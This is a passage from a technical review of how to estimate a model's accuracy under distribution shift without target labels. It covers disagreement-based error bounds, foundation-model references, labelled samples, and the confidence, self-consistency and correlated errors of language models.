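In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class has 100 times as many images as the rarest. Networks trained on such data often mistake rare classes for common ones but seldom do the reverse. The target set contained only the two rarest classes, with 95 kinds of synthetic corruption applied. Li and colleagues compared the usual predictors with versions that have a separate setting for each predicted class. For example, the cut-off for "cat" is set so that, on the labelled source images, the share of "cat" answers above it equals the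 accuracy of all "cat" answers. The table gives the estimation errors in percentage points.

| Predictor | One setting for all classes | A setting for each predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, uncorrected | 57.0 | – |
| Difference of confidences | 36.1 | 34.1 |
| Average confidence after rescaling | 28.8 | 27.4 |
| Average Thresholded Confidence | 23.1 | 15.7 |

These figures measure how far the estimates were from the true accuracy, unlike the rank correlations in ODP-Bench. Uncorrected confidence was off by 57 points even though no spurious feature was involved. Separate cut-offs reduced the error of Average Thresholded Confidence by about a third, to nearly 16 points.

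The task was probably easier than it would be in practice, because Li and colleagues made only the training set unbalanced. Their labelled validation images still contained the rare classes in normal numbers. An operator whose labelled data is as unbalanced as the training data would have few examples for setting the rare classes' cut-offs. Li and colleagues recommend checking a small labelled sample from the target when the relation between confidence and correctness may have changed.

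A similar problem can arise without neural networks or a new distribution. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) used random forests to predict a property of candidate drugs. The method returns a set of plausible labels for each compound and accepts the prediction if the set contains only one. It accepted predictions for 95% of the compounds, and 89.7% of those predictions were correct. In the minority class, it accepted predictions for 84% of the compounds, but only 58.4% of those were correct. Calibrating each class separately raised the accuracy of accepted predictions in the minority class to 88.8%.

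Separate settings for each class would probably help less with a spurious feature. If a classifier mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird, the "landbird" cut-off would apply to it, as it does to real landbirds. The operator would need a separate setting for each background as well.

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that such grouping can make the target error identifiable without target labels. The theorem assumes that the operator knows which group each input belongs to, and that only the proportions of the classes within each group have changed. For two classes, the error in group $a$ is then

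$$\pi_a\,(1 - \text{TPR}_a) + (1 - \pi_a)\,\text{FPR}_a$$

where $\pi_a$ is the share of positive cases in that group in the target. $\text{TPR}_a$ is the share of positive cases that the classifier recognises, and $\text{FPR}_a$ is the share of negative cases that it wrongly classifies as positive. The operator can measure both rates on labelled source data.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier recognises 40% of the blond men in the source and wrongly calls 2% of the other men blond. In a target consisting only of men, it answers "blond" for 40%. One way to estimate the share of blond men is

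$$\pi = \frac{0.40 - 0.02}{0.40 - 0.02} = 1$$

All the men must be blond, so the error is 60%, and the operator has found it without any target labels. The calculation works because someone has recorded each person's sex and labelled enough blond men in the source to measure the 40%. CelebA includes these annotations, but most collections of photographs have no record of the feature that turns out to be spurious.

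## Looking for evidence that the model itself ignores

An operator who doesn't know which feature is spurious can still look for evidence beyond the model's own answers. One method searches the network's internal features, including those the final layer hardly uses, for a rule that would make the model wrong. Another compares the model's predictions with those of a general-purpose image model that learned from different data.

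### A critic trained to disagree

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, compute an upper bound on a model's target error instead of a best guess. Let $\epsilon_S(h, h')$ be the share of source inputs on which two classifiers give different answers, and $\epsilon_T(h, h')$ the same share on the target. The disagreement discrepancy is the difference:

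$$\Delta(h, h') = \epsilon_T(h, h') - \epsilon_S(h, h')$$

If $h$ is the model and $y^*$ the true labelling rule, then disagreement with $y^*$ is simply error, so

$$\text{target error} = \text{source error} + \Delta(h, y^*)$$

Nobody knows $y^*$ on the target. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore replace it with a critic $h'$, a second classifier that they train to have as large a discrepancy as possible:

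1. They freeze the network and use either its last-layer features or its raw outputs as the critic's inputs.
2. They train a linear classifier on these inputs to give the same answers as the model on the source and different answers on the target. Neither part of this training needs target labels.
3. They repeat the training with other starting weights and settings, and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.
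4. They add this discrepancy to the source error, along with an allowance for the limited number of examples.

With $n_S$ source and $n_T$ target examples, the bound holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true rule:

$$\text{target error} \;\le\; \text{source error} + \hat{\Delta}(h, h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}}$$

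Suppose a model has a source error of 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of source inputs and 32% of target inputs. The discrepancy is 30 percentage points, so the target error is at most 35% plus the allowance. With 1,000 examples from each distribution and $\delta = 0.01$, the allowance is 10.7 points, so the operator can expect an accuracy of at least 54%.

No method can work under every shift, so the bound needs a condition, which here is $\Delta(h, y^*) \le \Delta(h, h')$. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is usually safe to assume because the critic was designed to make this model fail and the true rule was not. A linear critic should therefore find a larger discrepancy than the true rule has, even if the true rule is not linear.

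### How often the bound held

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image benchmarks. The shifts included corrupted photographs, tissue images from other hospitals, later satellite images, unfamiliar subtypes of familiar classes, and a change from photographs to paintings and sketches. None of the benchmarks centres on a known spurious correlation. The table leaves out networks trained to make source and target features alike.

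| Method | Estimation error | Estimates no higher than the true accuracy | Average overestimate when too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.106 | 12% | 0.118 |
| Difference of confidences | 0.105 | 17% | 0.122 |
| Average Thresholded Confidence | 0.067 | 30% | 0.084 |
| Confidence Optimal Transport | 0.069 | 26% | 0.085 |
| Critic on internal features | 0.281 | 100% | – |
| Critic on raw outputs | 0.150 | 99% | 0.001 |
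| Critic on raw outputs, no allowance | 0.083 | 76% | 0.072 |

Average Thresholded Confidence was too optimistic in 70% of the tests. The critic on raw outputs was too optimistic in about 1%, and by only a tenth of a point in those cases, but its estimates were on average twice as far from the true accuracy. Some of this error comes from small samples. A few targets had only 68 images, and for those the allowance for sample size alone is at least 18 points.

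An operator could also make a confidence-based estimate safer by subtracting a fixed margin. Rosenfeld and Garg tried this with margins learned from the other datasets. Average Thresholded Confidence then had the same estimation error as the critic, 0.150, and was safe in 94% of tests, but it overestimated accuracy by an average of 9 points in the rest. The critic's advantage is therefore in these rare bad cases, which should worry an operator who suspects a spurious correlation.

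The table leaves out networks trained to remove features that distinguish source from target inputs. The bound was less reliable for these networks, holding in only 75% of tests when computed from raw outputs. A critic with a large discrepancy behaves differently on source and target inputs, so it needs the features that this training removes.

The critic's training can also fail to reach the largest discrepancy. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues prove this in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* and trace the problem to the loss used to encourage disagreement when there are more than two classes. They replace it with $-\log(1 - p_y)$, where $p_y$ is the critic's probability for the model's answer. The new loss found the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. The bounds became more reliable, but for small $\delta$ they still failed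 more often than $\delta$ allows.

Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, tighten the bound. Where source and target inputs overlap, training pushes the critic to agree and disagree with the model at once, so they train another classifier to distinguish source from target and give less weight to disagreement on target inputs that look like source inputs. On raw outputs, this reduced the estimation error from 0.153 to 0.119, but the share of tests in which the bound held fell from 98.9% to 93.4%. Their version also assumes that, in the overlap, the model is wrong no more often on the target than on the source. A broken spurious correlation could violate this assumption, because if a network's features encode little besides the digit, a bird image with the digit for cars looks like an ordinary source image of a car.

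### Applying the critic to a network that uses only the digit

Rosenfeld and Garg did not test their bound on such a network, so the bound's behaviour here is inferred from the definitions. If the digits in Shah and colleagues' paired images of digits and vehicles are shuffled in the target, a model that classifies each pair by its digit has a source error of zero and a target error of 50%.

If the network's features also encode the photograph, a linear critic can base its predictions on the photograph. It then agrees with the model on every source image and disagrees on half of the target images, so the discrepancy is 50 points. The bound is 50% plus the allowance, which is right. Training favours this critic even without target labels, because using the photograph is the only way to disagree with the model on target images without also disagreeing on source images. Ensembles trained for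 diversity depend on the same effect.

If the features $\phi(x)$ record only the digit, the bound fails. Randomising the pairs does not change how often each digit occurs, so the features have the same distribution on both datasets, and every critic built on them disagrees with the model equally often on both:

$$\phi(x_{\text{source}}) \text{ and } \phi(x_{\text{target}}) \text{ identically distributed} \;\Longrightarrow\; \Delta(h, h') = 0 \text{ for every critic } h'$$

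The bound is then the source error plus the allowance, which would suggest a nearly perfect model.

Between these extremes, suppose that a critic can recover the photograph's class from the features with accuracy $a$. It disagrees with the model on a share $1 - a$ of source images and on half of the target images, because the digits there are random. Its discrepancy is

$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2} - (1 - a) = a - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

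With $a = 80\%$, the bound is 30% plus the allowance, so it holds only if the allowance is at least 20 points.

Rosenfeld and Garg justify their condition by appealing to simplicity. If every reasonably simple rule that fits the source implies a low target error, they consider it more likely that the error is low than that the true rule is very complex. This is sensible for many shifts, but simplicity bias can make it misleading. Training on the paired images produces features that make the digits easy to separate but not the photographs, so the true rule is complex in terms of those features.

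Mishra and Liu's general form of the bound includes another term, $\lambda$, that covers this case. Like the $\lambda$ in Stavropoulos's bound, it cannot be measured without target labels. For features that record only the digit, $\lambda$ is 50%, and adding it would correct the bound. Mishra and Liu set it to zero by assuming that the same true rule applies to both distributions.

The critic's inputs also matter. With two classes, the model's answer depends only on the difference between its two raw outputs. If one output rises by as much as the other falls, a linear critic can only move the cut-off on that difference, so it has much the same limitation as confidence. A critic that uses the internal features could detect a photograph that the final layer does not use, but the bounds from those features were 28 points from the true accuracy on average.

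### What the features still contain

Whether a critic could work in practice depends on how much information about the complex feature the network retains after training. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson measured this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks from scratch on two-class images with a handwritten zero or one in the top half. The bottom half, which determined the label, showed another digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck. They then froze each network and fitted a linear classifier to its last-layer features, using labelled images in which all combinations of top and bottom classes were equally common.

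When the top digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, the linear classifier recovered the bottom half almost as well as a network trained only on the bottom half. At 100%, the networks' predictions depended only on the top digit, but the linear classifier recovered a bottom digit 99% of the time.

For cars and trucks, however, the linear classifier did about as well at 100% correlation as it did with a network that had seen only digits, where its accuracy on the worst combination was 61.4%. If a critic did no better, its discrepancy would be about 11 points. With 1,000 examples from each distribution, the error bound would then be about 22% for a model that is wrong half the time. Tsoy and Konstantinov's results for ten-class images are consistent with this.

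Pretraining improves the chances of finding evidence that the model ignores. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its accuracy was 38.4% on the worst group, but 94% after they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had kept the features that describe birds, which resembles the result in which the frozen pretrained network classified 77% of the randomised digit images correctly. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's raw output for a Waterbirds image was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. A critic that receives only the sum cannot separate the two, so here too it would need the internal features.

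Other work on retraining the last layer mostly suggests that models still learn useful features when they rely on spurious ones. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) compares ordinary training with group DRO, which minimises the error of the worst group. The two methods learned features of similar quality, and most of group DRO's advantage came from how its final layer weighted them. *Complexity Matters* (2024) finds that retraining the last layer works by reducing the weight on neurons that encode the spurious feature.

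However, according to *Freeze then Train* (2022), a network learns the intended feature only if that feature is much less noisy than the spurious one. Otherwise, training leaves the network with worse features than it had after pretraining. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that the assumption that networks learn both features still lacks a theoretical justification, and their own theorem covers a case in which they do not.

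A critic is therefore most promising for a pretrained network, or for one whose training data contained some conflicting examples, and least promising for a network trained from scratch on a perfect correlation when the alternative feature is much more complex. An operator cannot tell from a small discrepancy alone which situation applies. Rosenfeld and Garg propose a warning score based on how quickly and steadily the critic reaches its highest agreement with the model on the source. They tested it by discarding features that a network had learned, and the result may not resemble a network that never learned them.

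### A reference from another model

In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li and colleagues look for evidence outside the network. Their method, Fused Reference Alignment Prediction (FRAP), uses CLIP or SigLIP, two foundation models trained on large collections of captioned images. These models classify an image by measuring its similarity to the name of each class. They were not trained on the operator's training set, so they should not associate a handwritten 1 with cars.

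The raw similarities differ little between classes and give almost uniform probabilities. FRAP sharpens them with a temperature $\tau$:

$$p_r(j) = \frac{e^{z_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/\tau}}$$

Here $z_j$ is the image's similarity to class $j$. If there are two classes with similarities of 0.30 and 0.25, for example, the first has a probability of 51% at $\tau = 1$ and 99% at $\tau = 0.01$. FRAP uses the temperature that brings the foundation model's probabilities closest, on average over the target images, to those of the model being evaluated.

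It then mixes the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident about the image. If $c_b$ and $c_r$ are the largest probabilities in the model's prediction $p_b$ and the foundation model's prediction $p_r$, the reference is

$$\hat{p} = \alpha\,p_b + (1 - \alpha)\,p_r, \qquad \alpha = \frac{c_b}{c_b + c_r}$$

The image's score is $\sum_j p_b(j)\,\hat{p}(j)$, which is high when the model agrees with the reference. A threshold predictor turns the scores into an estimate.

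Suppose the only classes are "bird" and "car". The model is 99% confident that a bird with the wrong digit is a car, while CLIP is 90% confident that it is a bird. The reference still assigns 57% to "car", but the score is only 0.56. If both models had answered "bird" with the same confidences, the score would have been 0.94. A cut-off between these two scores would flag the mistake, even though the reference is also wrong.

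Li and colleagues tested FRAP in 18 settings based on ten image datasets. Its average estimation error was 6.53 points with CLIP and 7.32 with SigLIP, compared with 6.72 for COTT, the best existing method, and 8.45 for Average Thresholded Confidence. FRAP with CLIP was the best method in 6 of the 18 settings. Its overall lead over COTT comes from the four CIFAR settings. In the other 14, its error averaged 6.9 points, compared with 5.2 for COTT.

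Li and colleagues also replaced the foundation model with random predictions, and the average error rose only to 8.10 points. They take this as a sign of robustness. Random predictions contain no information about the images, so the result also shows how much FRAP relies on the model being evaluated, which is a weakness when that model is confidently wrong.

The four settings with unfamiliar subtypes give some evidence of this. Li and colleagues treated CLIP's answers as the true labels and compared the result with FRAP.

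| Target with unfamiliar subtypes | CLIP's answers as labels | FRAP with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Nonliving-26 | 0.9 | 6.7 |
| Entity-13 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Entity-30 | 3.2 | 5.5 |

Mixing in the model's own predictions made all four estimates worse. On satellite images, however, using CLIP's answers gave an error of 41 points, because CLIP is poor at that task, while FRAP's error was 3.4 points. An operator would need to know how well the foundation model recognises the classes before deciding how much to rely on it.

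Li and colleagues did not test FRAP on a dataset built around a spurious correlation. On randomised digits it would probably beat confidence, but the temperature step could make it less accurate. If the two models disagree on most target images, sharp probabilities from the foundation model widen the gap between them, so the procedure will tend to choose a temperature that flattens those probabilities. This reduces the foundation model's influence when that influence is most needed. A fixed temperature would avoid the problem. In the published tests, fixing the temperature made little difference with CLIP and reduced the average error with SigLIP from 7.32 to 5.65 points.

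A foundation model may also share the shortcut, and to the extent that it repeats the mistakes of the operator's model, FRAP cannot detect them. It is unlikely to have learned an arbitrary pairing of digits and vehicles. But ordinary photographs of waterbirds usually show water, so a model trained on captioned images could have learned to associate the two, as the operator's model did. Both would then classify a waterbird on land as a landbird, and the score would stay high.

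### Labelling a small sample

An operator could instead label some target inputs, chosen at random, and count the mistakes. With $n$ labels, the same inequality that Rosenfeld and Garg use for their allowance gives, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\text{target error} \;\le\; \text{observed error} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For $\delta = 0.01$, the margin is 15 points with 100 labels and 10.7 points with 200. The critic's allowance is also 10.7 points with 1,000 source and 1,000 target examples, and the critic's discrepancy is added to that.

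Labels compare even better with methods that give a best guess. For a model that is right half the time, an accuracy estimate from $n$ random labels is off by about $0.4/\sqrt{n}$ on average. About 40 labels therefore match FRAP's average error of 6.5 points, and 100 labels reduce the error to about 4 points.

| | Critic | FRAP | Labelled sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Labelled source, unlabelled target | Labelled source, unlabelled target | Labelled target |
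| Access to the model | Raw outputs or internal features | Probabilities | Answers only |
| Main cost | Training many linear critics | Running a foundation model on every image | Someone's time |
| Must hold | A critic finds at least the true discrepancy | The foundation model does not repeat the mistakes | The sample is random and the labels are correct |

The labelled sample requires no assumptions about the shift or what the network has learned. On the ten-class randomised target, the network that uses only the digit would get about nine out of ten examples wrong, so ten labels would be enough to expose it.

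Labels are less useful when the truth takes months to emerge, as with loan defaults, or when the target keeps changing and each change requires a new sample. A small sample can also miss a rare group. If one target image in a hundred conflicts with the spurious correlation, more than a third of random samples of 100 images will include no such image. A critic or foundation model could help by selecting images on which it disagrees with the model, which a person would then check. The error rate among those images would not represent the whole target, so the operator would still need the random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

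Labels can also repair the model. Kirichenko and colleagues retrain the final layer on a small labelled set in which the spurious correlation does not hold, which makes the network rely more on the intended feature. However, someone has to assemble that set, and balancing its groups requires knowing what the spurious feature is.

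## Agreement and confidence in language models

A foundation model can serve as a reference for someone else's classifier, but many operators now use one directly, most often a language model. A language model is a network trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Users then fine-tune it on a task or ask it a question. The evidence so far comes almost entirely from images, apart from CivilComments, a collection of online comments on which confidence and agreement ranked models well. Language models could fail in the same way as image models if they rely on shallow cues in a text and their scores stay high when a cue misleads them.

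### Making fine-tuned models differ

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* tests the line method, which estimates accuracy from how agreement between networks changes from source to target. Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network may be too alike for the method to work. The experiments therefore varied one thing at a time: the random starting weights of the final layer, the order of the training examples, or the 10% of the training data that each copy received.

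The image models were linear probes on CLIP. The text models were GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M, both tiny by current standards. One text task was to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, and the targets were passages from Amazon reviews and Reddit. The other was to decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the target was SNLI, a different collection of statement pairs. The table gives the estimation error as a percentage of the true value, so an error of 10% is 5 points when the true accuracy is 50%.

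| What differed between the models | Corrupted photographs | Amazon passages | Reddit passages | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the final layer | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Order of the training examples | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Subset of the training data | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

Only random starting weights reliably brought the agreement line close to the accuracy line. Otherwise the models agreed almost as often on the target as on the source, which makes the accuracy estimates too high. The paper offers no theory for this. Perhaps the random starting weights change little where the source data hardly constrain them, and then affect the answers on unfamiliar text. In that case much of the variation between models is random, and the models could still share any cue that helps on the training data.

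Mixing different pretrained networks, such as GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, also worked for text. With this mix, the line method's error on the Amazon and Reddit passages was 3.6%, compared with about 26% for plain agreement and 24% and 19% for Average Thresholded Confidence. However, the method was unreliable for pretrained models used without fine-tuning, which is closer to how most people use language models today. None of the target datasets was designed so that a known cue would stop predicting the label.

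### One model's repeated answers

Most language models sample each token from a probability distribution, so the same question can produce different answers. Self-consistency is the share of answers that match the most common one when a question is asked repeatedly. It resembles augmentation consistency, except that the sampling varies instead of the input.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) audited this score with data from 53 members of a graduate computer science course, who drew 50 answers per question from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 265,000 in all. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The table shows the results on GPQA.

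| Model | Average self-consistency | Most common answer right | Results with at least 80% agreement | Share of those that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason step by step | 79% | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 77% | 48% |

The largest model repeated itself most and was no more accurate than the mid-sized one. When at least 40 of its 50 answers to a question agreed, that shared answer was wrong almost half the time. On some questions, every participant who tried them gave the same wrong answer all 50 times.

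Using average self-consistency to estimate accuracy would have given a figure 41 points too high for GPT-4.1. A threshold predictor could remove this average error because it sets its cut-off on labelled examples. The audit did not include a shift from source to target, so it does not show how well such a cut-off would transfer. Self-consistency also separated right from wrong answers poorly. Its rank correlation with correctness was 0.20 for GPT-4.1 on GPQA and 0.31 on AIME.

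Ding found a similar pattern in a smaller test of three Anthropic Claude models newer than GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 GPQA questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Its overall accuracy was only 58%, surprisingly low for a leading model of 2026, so flawed questions or scoring may account for some of the apparent mistakes.

### The same mistake in different models

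Asking models from several companies would help if the models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. They used two public leaderboards, one with 349 models answering 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models answering 14,042. Ding made the same comparison between GPT-4.1 and the Claude models.

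| Models compared | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on the Hugging Face leaderboard | 42% | 13% |
| Pairs on the Helm leaderboard | 60% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% | 27% |

The last three rows are based on only 12 to 15 questions each, and the result for Opus could be due to chance. The chance baseline for the leaderboards assumes that models pick wrong options at random. This baseline is easy to exceed because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Ding's baseline accounts for each model's tendency to choose certain letters.

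An accuracy estimate can be close even when models share mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator has no labels and estimates a model's accuracy by how often it agrees with a second model. Both models are right on 55% of questions, only the first on 5%, only the second on 25%, and neither on 15%. The first model's accuracy is therefore 60%. If the models choose among three wrong options at random, they also agree on a third of the questions both get wrong, so total agreement is 60% and the estimate is exact. If they agree on 60% of those questions, as on Helm, total agreement is 64%. The estimate is then 4 points too high, far less than the overestimates on randomised digits. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used to grade others overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company.

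Simplicity bias can cause models to share mistakes by leading them to follow the same shallow cue in a question. Models can also share mistakes without simplicity bias, either because they learned the same gaps and misconceptions from similar training data or because the answer key is wrong.

A faulty answer key can produce the pattern even if the models make no mistakes. If the key is wrong on 3% of questions, two perfect models will appear to share all their errors. As models improve, questions with wrong keys make up a larger share of their apparent errors, which could explain part of Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models have more similar errors. In Ding's data, all four models were marked wrong on 6 of the 46 questions they had in common. On one of these, they all chose D and the key listed B.

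*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) uses 568 forecasting questions settled by real events, so mistakes in the answer key are a less likely cause of correlated errors. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier work. Some correlation is inevitable in forecasting, because a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

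Language models probably make some of the same mistakes because they share training data or design. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised the rate of identical mistakes by about 7 points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. But these comparisons used unaltered questions, so they cannot show how many of the mistakes came from a shallow cue.

### Changing the cue

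The position of an option is a very shallow cue. Ding reshuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions into two new random orders. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%, though the uncertainty ranges for mini overlap. GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's on only 56%.

Both models also chose D about 15% of the time, instead of the expected 25%, in both the original and the shuffled orders. This bias against D cannot explain the fall in accuracy, because the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters before shuffling. The models may have seen the questions in their published order during training, or the fall may be partly chance. In either case, sampling an answer 50 times with the options in one order makes it look more stable than it is. Shuffling the options, like altering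 the colours of the polar bears, helps only an operator who already suspects the cue.

Word overlap is closer to the simple features in the image experiments. For example, "The actor encouraged the lawyer" does not follow from "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer", even though every important word of the first sentence appears in the second. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) asked models to judge pairs like this, with overlap suggesting the right answer in half the pairs and the wrong answer in the other half. In the hardest set, where the sentence being judged is a complete clause of the other, GPT-4 was right on 97% of the pairs where overlap suggested the right answer and 80% of those where it suggested the wrong one. The figures were 78% and 47% for Gemini-Pro, and 96% and 1% for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

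Yuan and colleagues also added phrases such as "and green is not red" to ordinary pairs. These phrases do not change the right answer, but they add a cue, negation, that often accompanies contradictions. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 54%, and it answered "contradiction" more often. Not all of the loss is due to the negation, because repeating phrases such as "red is red" also reduced its accuracy, to 67%.

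In this experiment, the models also stated their confidence as a percentage. It rarely fell below 60%, and it exceeded accuracy by more on the sets with cues than on the ordinary set. Estimates of accuracy based on stated confidence would therefore have been less accurate where the cues misled the models. This matches the pattern in image classifiers, at least for language models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models may be less affected by these particular cues, since prompting GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the hardest conflicting pairs from 80% to 94%.

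### A surname that predicts a birthplace

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, controlled the cue during training, as Trivedi and colleagues had done with digits. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, university, employer and three other attributes. With probability $\rho$, a person's surname determined an attribute, and otherwise the attribute was random. They trained small language models from scratch on texts about 10,000 of these people, and further trained an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model on such texts.

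A model can use the surname, which is the simple feature, or memorise a separate fact for each full name. Wang and colleagues asked the models trained from scratch for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training texts and 2,000 new people, created by changing the middle names. They counted every answer about a new person as a hallucination, meaning a fluent but unfounded answer. They then tested how well several scores, including the probability of the answer and a probe on the model's internal features, separated the two groups.

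Some of the scores worked well when surnames carried no information, but they became much less reliable as $\rho$ rose to 0.9. When asked about new people, the models increasingly answered with the city linked to the surname, and these answers received scores similar to those for people the models had learned about. Training the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective, and models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million. In a variant where question wording was the cue, the probability score's almost perfect separation collapsed.

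This is the clearest evidence that a planted cue weakens confidence scores in language models, but it does not quite test an error predictor. If a new person came from the same population, the city linked to their surname would be right at least 90% of the time at $\rho = 0.9$, so high confidence would be justified. The experiment shows that the scores no longer indicate when a person is unfamiliar. A test closer to the randomised digits would use people whose surnames point to the wrong city and compare the estimated accuracy with the true accuracy.

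Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in larger models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, using factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. They measured how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. Stated confidence and self-consistency both rose with this overlap. In further tests on two smaller open models, most scores were barely better than random at detecting errors where the overlap was greatest. For example, when asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, a model answered the Association for Computing Machinery, which shares many articles with the phrase "computer scientist", instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The researchers did not plant these associations, so the overlap may also reflect other differences between the questions.

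None of these experiments measured agreement between separately trained language models while changing a cue, so whether agreement fails to predict their error, as it did on digits, remains untested.

### Scores that survive a shift

Other scores have remained reliable when the language or task changed, though these shifts were not designed to make a cue misleading. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) tested nine models that reason before answering. Their method, BASC, uses unlabelled questions that the model has answered at least twice to learn to predict self-consistency from a single answer. The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, when the training and test questions came from different languages or datasets.

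| Score | New language | New mathematics dataset | New question-answering dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 13.5 | 10.1 | 29.0 |
| Stated confidence | 17.5 | 13.5 | 39.8 |
| BASC | 7.6 | 9.5 | 15.7 |
| Self-consistency over 100 answers | 4.5 | 3.5 | 14.1 |

Direct self-consistency did best, partly because it involves no training on the source that a shift could invalidate. Its gap was 4 or 5 points in mathematics but 41 points for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, so its usefulness depends heavily on the model and the questions. Zollo and colleagues note that BASC will also fail if a model is consistently wrong.

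A simpler score can also transfer. In *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, Nguyen (2026) compared a model's average token probability with a classifier trained to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. The comparison used AUROC, which measures only how well scores rank answers. It is the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, and is 0.5 for random scores. The AUROC of token probability rose from 0.681 on a multiple-choice benchmark to 0.782 on a set of trivia questions, while that of the trained classifier fell from 0.662 to 0.546. The classifier had learned which kinds of question were easy in its training set, and this did not carry over to the trivia questions.

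Results for code are less encouraging. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two models write programs and judge whether the programs were correct. No score reliably predicted across benchmarks whether those judgements were right, and agreement among sampled programs had no consistent advantage over scores from a single pass. Scores that predicted whether the programs themselves worked transferred better, but largely because they identified problems the model tends to fail. This could be enough to estimate average accuracy on a new set of problems, but it helps little in choosing between two programs for the same problem.
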